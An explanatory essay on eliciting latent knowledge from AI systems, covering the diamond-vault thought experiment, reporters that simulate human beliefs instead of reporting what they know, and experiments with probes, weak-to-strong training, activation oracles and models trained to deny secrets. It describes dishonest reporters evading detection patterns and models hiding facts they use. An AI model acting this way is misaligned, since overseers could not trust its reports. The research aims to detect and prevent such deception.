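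AI assistants could extend what people understand, and the operator could use the new ideas to create harder cases. But gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, might learn some things with far fewer resources than people would need, even with assistants. For instance, a future network might predict how proteins fold using a fraction of the resources needed for one that could also explain why. Christiano and colleagues want a method that takes only slightly more resources than training the predictor, which might not be enough for people to learn everything the predictor has learned. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed people possible within that limit. They acknowledge that someone might show that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can, which would rule out this counterexample.

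A more speculative proposal, *imitative generalization*, uses training to search for the change in people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. If this worked, people would understand as much as the predictor. However, the best picture for prediction might not include diamonds or thieves, so people who adopted it couldn't use it to tell whether the diamond was in the vault. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people could study the new picture until its connection with familiar things became obvious, but they aren't satisfied with this answer, because someone would still have to explain how to recognize the right connection, which is the original problem.

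### Penalties for the human simulator

Even if both reporters answer the training questions correctly, training could still favor the direct translator by penalizing some other feature of the human simulator, most obviously its complexity. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only something like a dictionary between the predictor's terms and ours.

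But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's picture of the world moves further from ours. Saying how many people are in a room would take a long translation if the predictor represented only atoms, or the physical fields that make up atoms. The human simulator stays the same size whatever the predictor is like, so it becomes the simpler reporter once the predictor is large enough. This is the reverse of Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, because here the wanted solution is the one that grows. Christiano and colleagues concede that their example isn't realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. They still find it plausible that translating the inner workings of existing networks would already be quite complicated.

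A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The human simulator has to reason through the video for every question, while the direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. But the human simulator could still be faster if the predictor is so large that even looking up its work is slow, and if the training questions need only fairly easy human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues say this counterexample leaves much more hope than the earlier ones, because they can't rule out a set of training questions hard enough to keep the direct translator faster.

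Training could also penalize reporters for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor generates the video last, and the direct translator doesn't need the video because it can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out that a thief takes the diamond. The counterexample is a reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. Suppose a thief first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor works out what people will believe before it works out whether the theft will happen, so this reporter answers "yes" too early.

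Training could also penalize reporters that work with many predictors. The direct translator should work with only one, just as a dictionary for one language is useless for another, whereas the human simulator works with any predictor that outputs a video. However, a human simulator could check a few details of the predictor against a stored description and give nonsensical answers if they didn't match, so that it too worked with only one predictor. That description may be short if the predictor consists of a few physical laws applied to a huge number of atoms.

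The last proposal is to look for suspicious patterns across many answers. Suppose a certain way of accessing the computer's memory leads to tampering 49% of the time, but people put the chance at 1%. They also put the chance that the vault stops the thief at 1%, which is correct. The diamond then looks safe about half the time. When it does, the human simulator treats tampering and a successful defence as equally likely, because people think they are equally rare. Overall, it reports each about 25% of the time but almost never both, although two unrelated events this common should coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time, with no such pattern.

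A dishonest reporter might learn which patterns people check for and adjust its answers to remove them. Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this "very far from watertight", because finding the right adjustments might take more computation than translating honestly. After considering all the penalties, they are no longer sure the problem has any fundamental difficulty. If they had to act at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as unsafe if any of them reported tampering.

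### Why plan for the worst case?

Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as they find one plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. They worry that a method that works on AI systems about as capable as people could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also find it quicker to test ideas on simple imaginary cases than to wait for experiments. In *My research methodology*, Christiano accepts that this standard is much harder to meet. In 2021, he estimated about a 50% chance that a solution that works in the worst case exists.

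Christiano and colleagues spoke to many machine-learning researchers who doubted that this kind of theory could make progress without experiments to correct it. They also describe two reasons some people expect things to work out in practice. First, reporters trained on easy questions may turn out to answer hard ones honestly, or researchers may learn to read a network's beliefs directly. Second, we may need only weaker systems, whose work people can check piece by piece, and those systems could then help with the harder problem. Christiano and colleagues consider both possible but don't want to depend on either.

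*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues more generally that people often confuse several distinct reasons for assuming the worst. Christiano and colleagues give two reasons, which support different conclusions. If powerful systems might fail without warning, even a remote possibility that a reporter is a human simulator is a good reason not to trust it with anything irreversible. If simple cases are merely quicker to work on, a counterexample shows where to look for trouble but not how likely it is. None of the counterexamples shows that a reporter trained on a real network would be a human simulator. If a network represented the diamond's location in a single neuron, direct translation might be far simpler than simulating a human.

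The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 work, later offered prizes for new proposals. It evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of those people a total of $70,000. Friedl and colleagues still treated the problem as unsolved in 2026 and offered no solution. They also assumed that the people and the AI describe the world with the same variables. This assumption excludes the possibility that worried Christiano and colleagues most, which is that nothing in the predictor's state corresponds to a diamond. In that case, it is unclear what an honest answer to the owner's question would be.

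## Can experiments tell a report of belief from a copied label?

The diamond vault is a thought experiment, but researchers can set up smaller cases in which they know the right answers and choose the training labels. Such an experiment can distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator only if the labels and the model's own information disagree somewhere, since otherwise both would give the same answers.

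### Bob's wrong answers

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained language models to make systematic mistakes when the prompt contained the name Bob and to answer correctly when the name was Alice. In one task, the models had to say whether an addition equation was true. Bob's labels marked an equation true only if the first digit of the total was one too high, so the models learned to accept 24 + 31 = 65 and reject 24 + 31 = 55 when the prompt named Bob. In another task, Bob's labels treated the largest city in a state or province as its capital. Training each of eight language models on each of twelve tasks produced 96 models.

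The researchers then trained probes on the models' activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Each probe computed a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and was trained only on Alice's prompts and the easiest quarter of the questions. The hardest test used Bob's prompts and the hardest quarter of the questions. A probe's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

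A probe trained to predict Bob's own answers scored 0.53 against the truth, which served as the floor. A probe trained on correct labels for Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on her hard questions, which served as the ceiling. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

In Alice's prompts, the truth and the model's next answer are the same, so a probe could have learned to read either. In Bob's prompts, the two differ on questions where his labels differ from Alice's. On those questions, a memorizing reporter would score 0.5 by chance, a probe that read the model's next answer would match Bob's labels and score 0, and a direct translator would score 1. Probes on the middle layers mostly gave the true answer, which rules out memorization and reading the next answer as explanations of how they worked.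 Probes on later layers sometimes matched Bob's labels.

But this doesn't rule out the human simulator that worried Christiano and colleagues, which would make the same mistakes as the labellers. Alice's labels were correct on hard questions as well as easy ones, so a perfect simulator of Alice would also always be right. The experiment shows that a probe can ignore what a model is about to say, but not what a probe would do if the people who labelled its training questions were wrong about the hard ones.

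The models still contained the right answers. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on correct labels for Bob's prompts, it did almost as well as the corresponding probe for Alice's. The adding networks similarly repeated false sums while still computing the true ones. However, some probes with random weights also scored fairly well once the researchers had chosen which direction counted as "true", so a good score is easier to get than one might think.

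### Students that outdo their teacher

In weak-to-strong generalization, a more capable model learns from labels that a less capable one produced, including its mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a small model on correct labels. They then had it label new questions and trained a larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. The small model stands in for human supervisors, and the large one for a future system more capable than they are.

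In the notation of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the share of the performance gap that the student recovers is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the larger model answers 90 correctly when trained on correct labels. A student trained on the supervisor's labels agrees with the supervisor on 65 of the 70 questions it got right and 15 of the 30 it got wrong. The student is right on the other 15 of those 30, because disagreeing with a wrong yes-or-no answer means giving the right one, so its score is 65 + 15 = 80. It recovers (80 − 70)/(90 − 70), or 50%, of the gap between the supervisor and the larger model, even though it copied half of the supervisor's mistakes.

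A student that perfectly simulated its supervisor would recover 0%, while one that reported everything it had worked out for itself would recover about 100%. With models from the GPT-4 family, the results varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
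| chess puzzles | near 0% with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| predicting which of ChatGPT's replies people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% |

On all three kinds of task, students' agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so those students must have copied some mistakes. In the example above, the student agrees with the supervisor 65 + 15 = 80 times, although the supervisor is right only 70 times. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to learn them.

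Most of this copying can't have been memorization, because Burns and colleagues measured agreement on questions the students had not trained on, where a memorizing reporter could only have guessed. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the training questions once. It was learning the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes, as a human simulator would. Stopping at the best moment raised the recovered share by about 15 percentage points on language tasks, but finding that moment required correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from theory and experiments, that too much training makes the student fit the weak model's errors.

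To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median recovered share on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases, the student's answers matched the truth more often than they matched its training labels.

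The language results therefore rule out a pure simulator of the supervisor. The ChatGPT results don't come close to ruling one out, and neither do the chess results with the smallest supervisors. Even where students did well, it may be because a small model's mistakes are hard to imitate. In experiments with artificial mistakes, students recovered more when the mistakes were harder to copy. People's mistakes could be much easier to copy for a model trained on human writing, and Burns and colleagues think this difference may make their results too optimistic.

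### Describing activations in words

A probe outputs a single number, but a language model can take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. However, it may base its answers on the prompt. If the target model has just processed "the United States" and someone asks about the country's currency, the describing model can output "the dollar" without using any information about what the target represents. This is the human simulator's strategy, which is to answer as any informed reader of the prompt would.

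Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this by giving a model the text of the prompt instead of the activations. They also trained target models on invented people whose favourite foods, sports and other details the describing model had never encountered. These are the average scores for a describing model that had trained on questions about activations, with both models based on Llama 3.1 8B:

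| Subject of the questions | Right answers from activations | Right answers from the prompt's text alone |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary facts, such as currencies | 64% | 64% |
| invented people whose details fit stereotypes about their names | 33% | 15% |
| invented people with the details shuffled | 4% | 1% |
| invented people with invented details | 0% | 0% |

A memorizing reporter would have failed on the ordinary facts too, because those questions weren't in its training data. A direct translator should have done well in every row. The last row therefore counts against the direct translator, which leaves a reporter that combines the prompt with its own general knowledge. In the second row, the model reading activations probably scored somewhat higher because it had learned to answer briefly, since an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens.

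In the third row, the describing model scored higher against the original, stereotyped details than against the shuffled ones that the target had learned. Li and colleagues then trained the describing model on invented people as well. It answered about 24% of questions correctly when the target had also learned about these people, and about 27% when it had not. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers. But a describing model that faithfully reported what the target had learned should have done much better in the first case.

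These methods may have scored low partly because the target's activations did not contain a person's favourite food when it read only the name. A simple probe trained on those activations averaged about 25% on similar questions, so the information was hard to extract by any method. If so, the low scores would reflect what the target retrieved from a name as well as how faithfully the other model described it.

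More varied training seems to help. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describing models on about a million examples of three kinds. The models answered questions about hidden instructions, classified texts, and predicted the words before or after the ones that the activations came from. To feed in an activation $v$, the researchers scaled it to the length of the oracle's own activation $h$ at that position and added the two:

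$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

A repeat of the test used invented people and shuffled details. The oracles started from the original models and never trained on the invented people, so a reader of the prompt "My name is Maria Silva" could only guess her favourite food. Untrained describing models got about 5% right. The oracles got about 14% with three openly available target models and 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5. A human simulator can't account for the improvement, because the prompts contained no more information than before.

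Still, 14% is far below the more than 80% that the target models scored when asked directly. As with Anya's employer, the target models' accuracy depended on the form of the question, and they did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the oracles often guess wrong without signaling any uncertainty. The results therefore show that some information reaches the oracle from the target model, but a particular answer may still come from the oracle itself.

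### Models that keep a secret

Information should be easier to find in a model's activations when the model needs it for its current task. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. Another followed encoded instructions, and a third gave advice suited to a woman, or to a man, but said it had no information about the user's sex. Tests confirmed that the models used these facts.

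In this experiment, the training labels include the model's denials that it knows the user's sex, even though its advice depends on it. When asked directly, a direct translator would name the user's sex. A reporter that had learned only to give the approved answer would say it didn't know, leaving a reader with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

Cywiński and colleagues gave internal readings to a smaller language model acting as an auditor, to test whether they improved its guesses. One reading listed the words that a middle layer's activations made most likely, and another described recurring patterns in the activations. The readings significantly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings on everyday questions, where the replies also contained clues. Readings taken from the model before its secret training gave no such improvement, except in the encoded-instruction case, where the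 original model could already partly decode the instructions. This control makes it hard to argue that the auditor was only reading the prompt or drawing on its own knowledge.

The researchers got better results with a much cruder method, in which they started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue. This succeeded over 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's sex, but much less often for the secret word. The models had learned to deny the fact in their usual role, but they could still produce it when continuing a text.

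Internal readings were less useful when someone asked for the secret directly, because a model can refuse without retrieving the secret. Its activations may then contain nothing for a direct translator to report, so a blank reading is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact.

On these models, the activation oracles named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the earlier internal readings, and scored 59% instead of 52% on the encoded instructions. This is good evidence that they can report something that neither the prompt nor the reply states. The result may not carry over to secrets that models acquire in ordinary training. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two kinds of model almost entirely on examples involving the secret, which left traces so strong that the internal readings looked unrealistically effective. They weakened the traces by mixing in ten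 times as much unrelated conversation.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suspected that training encouraged the oracles to reconstruct the prompt, because predicting the next words of a web page mostly requires knowing the words before them. They had another language model split a target's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This change raised the oracle's score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435. The improved oracles were less vague and invented fewer details, but they still made things up frequently.

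### What the experimenters already knew

In each of these experiments, the researchers had the right answers. Mallen and colleagues could work out the sums, Li and colleagues had invented the people, and Cywiński and colleagues had chosen the secrets. The owner of the vault, by contrast, doesn't know whether the diamond is there. Suppose two reporters answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions that nobody else can answer, and they disagree on 100. Exactly one reporter is wrong on each of those 100, but we can't tell which. We can't calculate the share of a performance gap either, because all three figures in the formula depend on knowing the right answers.

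The experimenters also used correct answers before the final test. Burns and colleagues compared their student models with the correct labels many times while developing their methods, although they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each kind of secret and kept the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. Someone questioning a model about a fact that nobody knows could not choose between questions this way.

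One reply is that researchers can test a method where the answers are known, then use it where they aren't. Mallen and colleagues took a similar approach. They trained probes only on questions they treated as easy to check, and used the known answers to hard questions only to measure success. They chose which layer to probe with a rule based only on scores on the easy questions, though they proposed the rule after seeing that middle layers worked best.

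The strength of this reply depends on how closely the questions experts can answer resemble those nobody can. Burns and colleagues point out that their models' original training data probably included answers to many of the test questions in some form. Future models may have information that nobody wrote down, which could be harder to bring out. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, an older image network, to label pictures for a newer model that had learned from images without labels. The newer model still did much better than AlexNet. But *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) describes a version of this test with AlexNets at different stages of training, in which the recovered share fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker.

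### Checks that need no right answers

Experiments can test some properties of an honest reporter without an answer key. Burns and colleagues suggest that an honest reporter should sometimes disagree with its supervisors, give consistent answers, and require only small changes to the model during training. Disagreement is the easiest to measure. If people and a probe each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 18% of the questions and both be wrong on only 1%. A probe that perfectly simulated people's answers would never disagree with them, and both would be wrong on the same 10%.

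For this reason, as Mallen and colleagues note, a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than people, provided it makes different mistakes. The 18% alone wouldn't prove this, because a probe that copied every human mistake and added random ones of its own would also disagree with people.

Consistency is harder to use. Mallen and colleagues tried contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. It recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from all the questions, including the hard ones and Bob's. The extra questions didn't help, even though the method needs almost no labels. Consistency also can't rule out a human simulator, because people can be consistently wrong. Someone fooled by a photograph of the diamond will say both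 that it is in the vault and that nobody has stolen it.

Another approach is to ask an oracle the same question many times and keep only the answers it repeats. When Bauer and colleagues tried this with the secret words, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. At least 8 of 10 answers agreed in 19.4% of cases, and the agreed answer was right in 94.3% of those. This method filters out random inventions but not mistakes the oracle makes every time, such as those copied from its labellers. Bauer and colleagues also needed to know the secret words to calculate the 94.3%.

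Instead of asking for the right answer, a detector could look for cases in which a model arrives at its output in an unusual way. Mallen and colleagues collected the probes' scores at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the scores $x$ for a new prompt were from the usual pattern:

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for the easy questions, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the scores normally vary and how they vary together. The best detectors had a 95% chance of rating a randomly chosen hard question with Bob's name as more unusual than one with Alice's, although they had never seen an example with Bob's name. Some of this success may come from the name itself, since the figure was still between about 70% and 90% in three tasks where the models behaved almost the same with either name.

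A detector could help protect the vault without locating the diamond. The owner could refuse every plan it flagged, though this would also rule out some harmless plans that happened to be new. The detector would miss a theft if the predictor processed the tampered video in the same way as an ordinary one.
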